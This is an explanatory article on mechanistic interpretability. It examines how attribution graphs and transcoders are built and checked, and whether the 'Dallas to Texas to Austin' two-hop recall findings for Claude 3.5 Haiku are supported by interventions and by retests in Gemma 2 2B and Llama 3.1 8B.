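# Do the 2025 attribution-graph findings on two-hop recall and rhyme planning hold in the original language models?

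## How attribution graphs are built and how they can be checked against the network

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes from a prompt to the next word it produces. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

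In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a pair of papers on attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method and evaluated it mostly on 18L, a small 18-layer research model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model released in October 2024. Other researchers have since examined two of their findings. The first is that the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas through an intermediate internal step that represents Texas. The second is that it selects a rhyme word before starting the line that will end with that word.

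Lindsey and colleagues computed the graphs behind both findings from a stand-in network, which they had trained to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs therefore describe the underlying model, meaning the trained language model itself, only indirectly. No outside researchers are known to have repeated the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the outside evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download.

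### Inside a transformer

All the models studied are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents that token alone, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

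Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both add to the vector at each position. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, called its attention pattern, and uses them to add a transformed mixture of the vectors at those positions. MLP layers work within a single position, passing its vector through a large bank of neurons and adding the result back. On the Dallas prompt, attention must therefore carry anything the network has stored about Dallas to the end of the sentence, where the answer is produced.

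A single neuron in an MLP layer tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore looked for units other than neurons to study.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a trained component that imitates an MLP layer. It receives what the layer receives and tries to output what the layer outputs, but it does so with a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at once. These units are its features. In the notation of Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, who use transcoders on the open Qwen-3 models, a transcoder computes

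z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the input to the MLP layer, z is the long and mostly zero list of feature activations, and f is a simple threshold-like function. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream when it does.

People label each feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words its decoder direction promotes. These labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues report several such mistakes in simple addition, where they could check a label by plotting the feature's response to every pair of two-digit numbers. Using text examples alone, they had mislabeled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as "the sum ends in 5".

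The transcoder just described is a per-layer transcoder: it reads at one layer and reproduces that layer's output only. Anthropic's team used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature also reads at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The stand-in's version of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

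ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

Training jointly minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the true MLP outputs and a penalty on having many features active. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and an error of about 11.5%.

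The transcoder's training objective rewards correct output and sparsity, but not computing that output the way the underlying model does. Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function, and they use the phrase "mechanistic faithfulness" for the property that training does not secure. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside test of the method, reports that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) find interesting structure semi-automatically, but also reports hints that sparse replacements break a computation up differently from the original model. A replacement artefact is a pattern in a graph that comes from how the transcoder was trained rather than from how the underlying model computes. The tendency of CLTs to shorten multi-step circuits may be one such artefact.

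### From replacement model to graph

A replacement model is the original model with a transcoder in place of each MLP layer. Attention works as usual, but the sum of the active features' decoder vectors replaces each MLP output. Errors accumulate across layers. A small error at layer 3, for example, changes the input to layer 4, so the transcoder there receives a vector unlike those in its training data.

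With the largest CLT on 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model and the underlying model had the same top next token only 50% of the time. To exclude trivial predictions, they tested only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure is specific to 18L and should not be applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs less well.

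It is hard to draw conclusions about the original model from a replacement that disagrees with it this often, so the team built a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They ran the underlying model on the prompt, recorded its attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the divisors it uses to rescale vectors between layers), and froze both at the recorded values. Then, at every position and layer, they added an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's output.

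With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly matches the underlying model's outputs and internal vectors on that prompt. This match is not evidence about mechanism, because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. A transcoder with random weights would match just as exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and diverges from it farther away. An informative test is to perturb both networks and compare how they respond.

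The attribution graph is a picture of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output words. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s→t) measures how much each unit of that activation contributes to the target. To compute w, one takes the source's decoder vectors at all layers before the target, carries them forward along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and takes the dot product with the target's encoder vector. The calculation is linear because everything on these routes is frozen. With per-layer transcoders, the source has only one decoder vector, so the weight is the product of that vector, the frozen Jacobian (the matrix that sums up the routes) and the target's encoder vector.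 *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the weight in this form for the open model Gemma-3-4b-it.

A toy case with made-up numbers may help. Suppose the residual stream has just two dimensions.

- The source feature sits at layer 3, on the word "Dallas", with activation 4. Its decoder vectors are (0.5, 0) for layer 3 and (0.25, 0.5) for layer 4, which add up to (0.75, 0.5).
- The target feature sits at layer 5, on the last word of the prompt, with encoder vector (1, 2). The dot product is 0.75 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.75.
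- The only route between the two positions is an attention head in layer 5. It gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.5 and copies what it finds there unchanged. So w = 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875.
- The edge weight is 4 × 0.875 = 3.5.

If the target also receives 1.0 from a token embedding and −0.5 from an error term, its total input is 3.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 4.0. With a threshold of 2, the target feature is active at 4.0. Removing the source lowers the total to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the target switches off.

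Attribution graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, but a pruning step removes most of them. At the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas", and the published diagrams show these supernodes.

Error terms in an attribution graph have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. In an obfuscated request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues found that nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace the model's refusal back to its source. Attention patterns are also frozen, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended there. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the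 graph for "Sally" traces it to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes and a biased sample.

### What an edge is worth

It matters which network a statement describes. "The Texas feature contributes 3.5 to the Austin feature" describes the local replacement model on one prompt, while "The model's answer changed when we suppressed the Texas features" describes the underlying model. A third kind of statement, very common in these papers, is "suppressing the Dallas features brought the Texas features down". Here the researchers intervened in the underlying model but measured the result with the transcoder's encoders, so the claim depends on both the model and the transcoder.

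Lindsey and colleagues used the graphs to form hypotheses, then tested them by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so the 2025 findings are not only about a stand-in model. It is still unclear how much those interventions establish. Grading the available checks by how much they depend on the transcoder helps answer this.

The edges in an attribution graph depend entirely on the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested how far these edges can be trusted by perturbing the local replacement model and the underlying model in the same way, with attention frozen in both, and comparing the resulting changes. They added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, added a random vector, or perturbed a feature further upstream. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction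 and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4 (0 means perfect agreement).

Agreement worsened with each later layer. The predicted direction of the effect became gradually less accurate. Its predicted size became very inaccurate, more so with larger dictionaries, perhaps because the local replacement model does not recompute the normalisation denominators as the real network does. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities.

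Both findings are claims about routes that run through many layers, either from Dallas to Texas to Austin or from a rhyme sound to a planned word to the end of a line. Graphs predict the underlying model least well over such long routes. A single edge between neighbouring layers deserves some trust, but a whole chain deserves much less.

### Steering with the transcoder's own vectors

The next level of checking is to steer the underlying model along a feature's decoder direction. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the model's internal state at given layers and positions. This is more complicated with CLT features because each one has decoder vectors for many layers. Suppose a feature feeds layers 2 and 3, and in the real network the activity at layer 3 partly results from the activity at layer 2. Adding the feature's vector at both layers then counts its effect twice.

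Anthropic's answer was constrained patching. It goes like this:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt without interference. Record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the feature activations.
2. Choose the features to change and a range of layers. The last layer of the range is the intervention layer.
3. Multiply the chosen activations by some factor, for instance −1, and work out how this alters the MLP output at each layer of the range.
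4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these altered values, and keep all attention patterns as recorded.
5. Let the model run on from the intervention layer. The later MLP layers are the network's own, and they respond to the altered state however they do.

Constrained patching therefore prevents layers inside the range from responding to a change. For example, if the real layer 4 would normally compensate for a change at layer 3, it can't do so. Iterative patching allows such knock-on effects by recomputing the features layer by layer. But it requires repeated encoding and decoding, which can cause cascading errors, and the team considered it less suited to testing particular edges.

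In the toy case, multiplying the source feature by −1, with layers 3 and 4 as the range, changes its contribution to the target from 3.5 to −3.5 and lowers the target's total input from 4.0 to −3.0. An experiment on the real network almost has to confirm this, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The experimenter puts the source's decoder vectors into the network, holds fixed everything that could interfere, and takes the dot product with the target's encoder. Ameisen and colleagues concede that direct feature-to-feature effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed" by such experiments, and are certain to be confirmed when the intervention layer is the one at which the target reads.

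Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting some word. Suppressing A automatically lowers B, so the informative results are the effects on C and on the word. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output, which can be read without a transcoder.

The same caution applies to the best summary figure for the method. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured the effect on downstream features. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is a decent correlation, but it concerns the size of the effects and not their sign. The patch also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the agreement will have been guaranteed.

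The perturbation experiments have other weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues usually perturbed whole groups of features at once, tried several intervention layers, and kept the layer with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, or inject new ones at well above their typical strength, before the output changed. They suspect this is because each feature captures only part of the real mechanism. That is plausible, but such strong perturbations may also put the network into states it never enters on its own. However, they chose their labels and groupings before measuring any perturbation, so they could not have fitted them to the results.

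A CLT feature's decoder vectors are trained on the MLP outputs of all later layers. The later decoder vectors of a feature labelled "Texas" may therefore include some of what the network computes after it has identified Texas, such as a push towards "Austin". Injecting the feature would then change the answer whether or not the network uses a separate Texas step. Even a clean change in the output would therefore prove only that the vector has a causal effect in the underlying model, not that the label describes what the vector does.

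Per-layer transcoders avoid that problem because each of their features adds to only one layer. They also allow a more precise test. Hanna and Ameisen change the features of interest twice, once with the rest of the network free to respond and once with all other features frozen. The frozen run isolates the direct effect, and the difference between the two runs is the effect through intermediate features. However, the vectors still come from a trained dictionary.

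### Checks that use no dictionary

The most independent check doesn't use the transcoder. Researchers can intervene on the network's own neurons, which are harder to interpret than transcoder features but are part of the original model. They can also steer the model without relying on feature labels. They average the residual stream over prompts with some property, subtract the average over prompts without it, and add a multiple of the difference, called a steering vector, while the model runs.

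Activation patching is even simpler. Researchers run the model on prompt A and save its internal state at a given layer and position. They then run it on prompt B, swap in the saved state at the same layer and position, and check whether the output moves towards the output for A. The result is often scored as the fraction of the gap that the patch closes. If the model's preference for A's answer over B's is 4 on prompt A and −2 on prompt B, the gap is 6 points, and a patch that raises the preference on prompt B from −2 to 1 closes half of it. Repeating this across layers and positions shows which ones carry the information that determines the output, which gives direct evidence for or against a claim like "the model holds its rhyme at the line break".

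What a swap can show depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *How to think about activation patching* describes a model as a very large collection of circuits, many of which run on any given input. If A and B differ in a single detail, most of those circuits do the same thing on both prompts, and the swap leaves them undisturbed. With five differences, the saved state can carry all five, and the experimenter cannot tell which of them changed the output.

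Patching a whole state requires no dictionary and can locate the information that drives an answer, but it does not identify the concept involved, while a transcoder feature comes with at least a proposed name. A null result from patching is also ambiguous, since the model may have a second copy of the information at another position. The two approaches are best used on the same claim. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, only feature-based tests are on record. Lindsey and colleagues used CLT features to test both the Dallas prompt and their rhyming couplet about a carrot. The dictionary-free evidence comes from open models.

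## The Dallas, Texas, Austin experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model could also reach the answer without representing Texas, for instance by having memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training. Lindsey and colleagues call this a shortcut. They concluded that on this prompt the model performs "genuine two-step reasoning" and also uses a shortcut.

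All of this happens before the model produces its next word, so "Texas" never appears in the text. Texas is the intermediate entity, the unstated link between the question and its answer. Finding out whether the model uses it requires examining the model's internal computation.

### The feature groups and the graph

The claim concerns groups of features, which Lindsey and colleagues sorted by hand, so it helps to know what they put in each group.

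The "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Others respond to the idea more broadly. One is active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another on words for "capital" in several languages. A separate group, "say a capital", contains features that make the model more likely to name a capital. One promotes various U.S. state capitals. Another mainly promotes the capitals of countries, although it is most active on lists of U.S. states and their capitals. A third promotes words that seem unrelated, but it often activates just before the name of a country's capital, which is why it is in this group.

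The features in the "Texas" group are active in different Texas-related contexts and are not specific to Dallas or Austin. One responds to text about Texas law and government. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the legal aspect is irrelevant on this prompt, and that together the features simply represent Texas.

Finally, the "say Austin" group contains features that promote the word "Austin". One of these is active on landmarks in central Texas. The researchers could have put it in the Texas group based on the contexts where it is active, but they classified it by the word it promotes most. Choices like this affect which connections count as passing through Texas. If Dallas activates the landmark feature, that connection counts as bypassing Texas, but it would count as passing through Texas if the feature were in the Texas group.

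The graph connects the groups as follows:

1. The Dallas features, with some contribution from features for "state", activate the Texas features.
2. In parallel, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features.
3. The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the score of "Austin". They do this directly and also by activating the "say Austin" features.
4. The Dallas features also have an edge straight to the "say Austin" features, without Texas in between.

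The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is the two-step recall, and the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" is the shortcut. Biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop: a source affects a target both directly and through an intermediary, and both effects have the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues found such loops in many of their graphs. They also found a late-layer feature that suppresses "Austin" in contexts where it is the likely next word. They suspect, but are not sure, that such features regulate the model's confidence.

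The second hop may be simpler than "two-step reasoning" suggests. The Texas features could favour many Texan words while the "say a capital" features favour many capitals, and "Austin" would then be the most likely output because both sets of features favour it. The model would need no separate operation that takes in a state and returns its capital. It would still be using Texas, since the answer would depend on which state's features were active. But similar overlap could also let the model go directly from Dallas to Austin. If the Dallas features favour Texan words too, they would combine with the "say a capital" features to produce "Austin" without the Texas features, and the model need not have memorised any particular sentence.

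Lindsey and colleagues are careful to say that the graph shows the *replacement* model performing multi-hop reasoning, and that this model's choice of "Austin" "hinges on" the chain through Texas. They used interventions to get evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

### Suppressing each group

They suppressed each group in turn in the underlying model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. They used constrained patching, which prevents the altered layers from reacting to the change. They then measured the other groups and examined the model's output.

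Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Lindsey and colleagues report that all the major effects they predicted from the graph appeared.

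These results are good evidence that the model handles the place and the type of answer separately. With the Dallas features suppressed, it still names a state capital, but the wrong one. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar separation in their small research model, 18L, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features strongly affected the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group of features.

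The Dallas result is much weaker evidence for the Texas step. The direct route and the route through Texas both start from Dallas, so suppressing Dallas should remove "Austin" whichever route the model uses. The drop in the "say Austin" features doesn't show which route it uses either. The graph has a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin", and constrained patching can force direct effects to appear, so the method itself may have produced some of the drop.

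Suppressing the "say a capital" features has a related problem. These features promote the names of capitals, so their label almost implies that the model will say something else when they are set to negative values. The result confirms that the features affect the output as described, but it adds little about how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Suppressing the Texas features is the most relevant intervention because it interferes with the route through Texas but leaves the edge from Dallas to "say Austin" in place. Even this result needs careful interpretation, for reasons explained below.

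### Replacing Texas with another place

Lindsey and colleagues reasoned that if the answer depends on an intermediate Texas step, replacing the Texas features with those of another state should make the model answer with that state's capital. To find another state's features, they graphed the model's response to a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". This graph had the same form as the first, with "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" in place of "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin".

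The researchers then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found on the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for other places, including some that are not U.S. states. These swaps changed the answer too, but the features for places other than U.S. states had to be injected at greater strength. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. This seems reasonable, because the prompt asks about a "state" and the "state" features contribute to the Texas group.

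The swap is the best evidence in the experiment because its result is specific. Random damage to a network can easily make it stop giving the right answer, but would hardly ever make it name the capital of the state the experimenter chose. Neither "California" nor "Sacramento" appears in the prompt. The Dallas features were also still active, so any direct route from Dallas to Austin presumably still favoured "Austin", and the injected features overrode it.

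However, although the swap should work if the model relies on a Texas step, it could also work if the model doesn't. Suppose the model normally answered this question entirely by the direct route. The prompt would still activate the "say a capital" features, and California features probably favour Californian words, so a strong enough injection could well produce "Sacramento" anyway. The successful swap still supports the two-step account, since a failed one would have been a serious problem for it, but the support is weaker than the striking result suggests.

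### From the interventions to two-step recall

The full argument for two-step recall has three parts:

1. On the Dallas prompt, a representation of Texas is active in the model.
2. Changing that representation changes the answer.
3. So the model normally reaches "Austin" through Texas.

It seems fairly safe to conclude that a representation of Texas is active. The encoders take Claude's own internal state as input, and several features that respond to Texas in different contexts are active. But these features would probably be active for almost any sentence about Dallas, including one about its restaurants, because a model that has learned what Dallas is will have associated it with Texas. Their activity therefore makes the two-step route possible, but it is weak evidence that the model takes it.

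The swaps clearly support the claim that changing the representation changes the answer. Exactly what the researchers changed remains uncertain, because the later decoder vectors of the "California" features may already promote "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues did keep a separate "say Sacramento" group, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

It would help to repeat the replacement of Texas with California on a different question about the state, such as "Fact: the largest city in the state containing Dallas is", to which the answer is Houston. If the injected features represent only the state, the answer should become "Los Angeles". If they also push towards the capital, "Sacramento" should become more likely, even though the prompt is about the largest city. Passing this test would show that the rest of the network treats the injected vector as a state and uses it differently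 depending on the question.

Claims about how the model *normally* reaches its answer are the hardest to justify. Swapping in a different state representation shows that the network can use one it is given. Suppressing the existing representation helps test whether the network needs it. Neither intervention measures how much of the ordinary answer comes through the Texas representation and how much comes directly from Dallas.

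For example, suppose the Texas route adds 3 points to the score of "Austin", the direct route adds 2, and no other word scores above 4. "Austin" then has the highest score, 5.

- Remove the Texas route and "Austin" drops to 2, so it loses. The Texas route looks necessary.
- Remove the direct route instead and "Austin" drops to 3, so it loses again. Now the direct route looks necessary too.
- Lower the best competing word from 4 to 1. "Austin" now survives the loss of either route, so neither looks necessary, although each contributes exactly what it did before.

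Whether a route is necessary thus depends partly on how close the competition is. Ameisen and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that a mechanism can matter without being strictly necessary, especially where several work in parallel. They are right, so if the model had still answered Austin with Texas suppressed, that would not have ruled out the Texas route. For the same reason, these tests can't establish which route contributes most to the answer.

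Negative suppression makes the problem worse. With the best competitor at 1, simply removing the Texas route leaves "Austin" ahead at 2. Setting the Texas features to −1 times their normal value changes their contribution from 3 to −3, so "Austin" falls to −1 and loses. An experimenter might conclude that the answer depended on the Texas route, even though "Austin" still wins when that route is removed. Lindsey and colleagues used negative multiples throughout, so a lost answer in their experiments does not show that plain removal would also lose it.

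The swap is just as insensitive to the split between the routes. Suppose that injecting California gives "Sacramento" 6 points and reverses the sign of the Texas contribution. With the original split of 3 points from Texas and 2 from the direct route, "Austin" ends at −1. If the direct route had supplied 4 points and Texas 1, "Austin" would end at 3. "Sacramento" wins in both cases, so someone who saw only the new answer couldn't tell whether the model relied mostly on Texas or hardly used it.

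To measure the split, one could suppress Dallas while holding the Texas features at their normal values, so that the Texas route keeps its full contribution. Any fall in the score of "Austin" would then come from the other routes out of Dallas. In the original example, the score would fall from 5 to 3, so the direct route would account for 2 of the 5 points. The suppression and swap experiments do not isolate the routes in this way. The edges of the attribution graph give a strength for each route, but only for the local replacement model, and the direct edge may be an artefact of the cross-layer transcoder.

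Lindsey and colleagues' conclusion about Claude is more modest than the third step of the argument. They claim that two-step recall happens on this prompt alongside a shortcut, and this could be true even if the Texas route were the smaller of the two. The experiments support that claim reasonably well, but they don't prove that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin only by thinking of Texas.

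The Dallas result comes from one sentence, and it is unclear how far it extends to others. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, and say they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but cannot guarantee them. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate steps in its head. That claim also draws on their other case studies, and the Dallas experiment alone could not support it. Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their own paper "very coarse", because the graphs make much more detailed predictions than experiments on whole groups of features can test. The Dallas interventions also acted on whole groups, so they have the same limitation.

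Extending the result to other questions about Texas is hard because transcoder features are often narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, even though many features promote that word. A prompt about Houston or El Paso could therefore activate a different set of Texas features from the Dallas prompt, even if the network itself uses one common representation of the state. Testing whether it does would require moving the Texas features found on one city's prompt into a question about a city in another state, and repeating this for many cities and several kinds of question.

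## Two-hop recall retested in open models

Most researchers who retested two-hop recall in open models used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with roughly 2 billion parameters. One group used Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. A positive result in either model shows that a language model can use Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. That makes the same account of Claude more believable, but Claude could still do it differently.

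### The Texas swap in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, came closest to repeating the original experiment. They wrote an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs and demonstrated it with the Dallas prompt on a different model. Two of the four authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, had also worked on Anthropic's 2025 papers.

Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2.5 million features for Gemma. The resulting attribution graphs contained a group of Texas features for the Dallas prompt and a group of California features for the Oakland prompt. An intervention on the Dallas prompt multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%. "Sacramento", which had not been among Gemma's five most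 likely words, rose to 30.3% and became the top prediction.

The second most likely token after the swap was "San", at 11.2%, which had also been missing from the top five before it. With the Texas features suppressed, "San" is more likely the start of San Francisco or San Diego than of San Antonio. So the California features seem to raise the probability of Californian place names in general, and "Sacramento" probably comes first because the rest of the prompt raises the probability of capitals. If so, Gemma's second hop is a simple overlap of these two effects, which could also explain Claude's.

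The swap has the same weaknesses as the one in Claude, and it concerns only one pair of states.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, extended the swap to all 50 states. They used the same model and a public CLT of about the same size, but sorted the features using fixed rules. They recorded which words each feature responded to in four or five short prompts about the concepts in the question, then grouped features that behaved alike. On the Dallas graph, this placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including one each for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

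For each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the first state's features, amplified the second's, and checked whether Gemma switched to the second state's capital. Unlike constrained patching, their method let attention respond to the change. The switch worked for 72.8% of pairs. Random features, matched in number and layer, worked for only 0.7%, even though they also searched for the best strength for these. Features chosen only for their influence in the graph worked for 4.2%. Strong interference with the network therefore rarely produces the right capital unless the features are related to the right state.

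They ran the same procedure on three other kinds of two-hop question:

| Gemma has to name | Pairs | Success with concept groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| the capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| the author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| the founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| the first name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

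These rates overstate the evidence for the middle step. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried the city, state and capital features, separately and in every combination, and counted the pair as a success if any version worked. Features for Sacramento promote "Sacramento" without going through California. The 72.8% is therefore an upper limit on how often the state features alone would have worked.

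Swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska almost never worked, whichever state was being replaced. Birardi and Paulo suspect this is because Gemma gives those states' capitals a low probability even without steering. If so, a swap can introduce the new state and still fail because the model doesn't reliably recall its capital.

### One hundred capitals with per-layer transcoders

One weakness of these swaps is that a CLT feature may also push the model towards the answer. Per-layer transcoders avoid this. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a public set of them on Gemma 2 2B. Their main aim was to save researchers time by having a language model, GPT-5 mini, sort the features of a graph, which can take an hour or two by hand. For each feature, GPT-5 mini read five text examples that activate it and the words it promotes, then wrote a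 short description. It then sorted the descriptions into named groups.

The retest used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". The intermediate entity was a US state in half the prompts and a country in the other half, such as Germany in the step from Munich to Berlin. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, kept only the 40 to 80 most influential nodes, and checked whether any group of nodes was labeled with the correct state or country.

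GPT-5 mini grouped features for the intermediate entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. Patel and colleagues inspected the other three by hand. Two contained features for the intermediate entity that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, and the third had no such features after pruning.

This is better evidence than an active Texas feature, which almost any sentence about Dallas would produce, because pruning had already discarded everything with little influence on the answer. But that influence was measured in the local replacement model, and the matching was fairly lenient, since a group called either "Texas" or "say Texas" could count. A few prompts were also easier than they look. One asks for the capital of the country containing Cancún, and because "Mexico City" begins with the name of the intermediate entity, features for Mexico could promote that answer without a second hop.

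Patel and colleagues used constrained patching to change Gemma's features for the state or country. Setting these features to 0 lowered the probability of the correct answer, and setting them to twice their normal value raised it. This held both for prompts that Gemma had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong.

Setting features to 0 only removes them, a test that the original experiment in Claude did not include. If removal alone lowers the probability of "Austin", the removed features must normally contribute some of that probability. Swapping features or multiplying them by a negative number cannot establish this contribution.

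Even though the correct capital's probability fell when the state features were set to 0, Gemma may often have still ranked it first, which would be expected if a direct route from the city also contributed. On prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, doubling the state's features helped the correct capital, so in at least some of these cases Gemma probably represented the right state, but too weakly to produce the right answer.

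GPT-5 mini sorted features by description alone, without using their layer or position, which leaves two doubts. A "Texas" group may mix early features on the word "Dallas" with late ones just before the answer, and a late Texas feature may itself promote "Austin".

The other doubt is that this kind of labelling may miss mechanisms that have no obvious name. Patel and colleagues also tried it on about 200 additions, for which Lindsey and colleagues had earlier described a mechanism with two parallel routes. Only 12 of 1,885 groups had a name that referred to a mechanism of arithmetic. Most were named after digits or other surface features of the prompt, and they still scored well on tests of whether their members belonged together. The pipeline is good at finding things with obvious names, such as Vermont. A direct association between a city and a capital has no named middle step to find,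 so the 97 graphs don't rule out such associations.

### Two Texas neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The Texas step could still come from the transcoders rather than from the model itself. Patel and colleagues partly checked this by rerunning their pipeline on Gemma's own neurons. They kept the 150 most influential neurons per prompt, and GPT-5 mini assigned only 21.6% of them to a group, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For the question about the state containing Burlington, only the transcoder graph has a Vermont group.

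That difference has two possible explanations. Superposition may spread "Vermont" over so many of Gemma's neurons that no single description mentions it, or the transcoder may make the middle step look neater than it is in Gemma. The missing group fits either explanation. Changing the neurons is a better test than describing them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University and the research lab Transluce, did change them in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They think the field gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons measured an MLP layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. They argue that this was the wrong place to measure, because the individual neurons are visible just before the mixing. A circuit measured there needs about 100 times fewer units.

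In their main test of this, Arora and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". When they set all but about 200 selected neurons to their average activity, the model's preference for the correct verb survived almost intact. When they did the same to the selected neurons instead, the preference almost disappeared. A few hundred neurons can thus explain a behaviour about as compactly as dictionary features can. These measurements don't cover the capitals task, where the evidence comes from steering.

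To find the important neurons, the method freezes the network's nonlinear operations at their values for a given prompt and traces the answer backwards through the resulting linear network. It scores each neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by its effect on the answer in this linear network. The choice of neurons therefore still relies on an approximation, but the method needs no trained dictionary and leaves no error terms, and the interventions act on the original network.

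To test two-hop recall, the researchers gave 50 questions about state capitals to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand because their automatically generated descriptions looked especially meaningful, and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had used: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Texas group has two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21, out of more than 450,000 in the network.

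They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed Llama's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, Llama named the capital of a different state.

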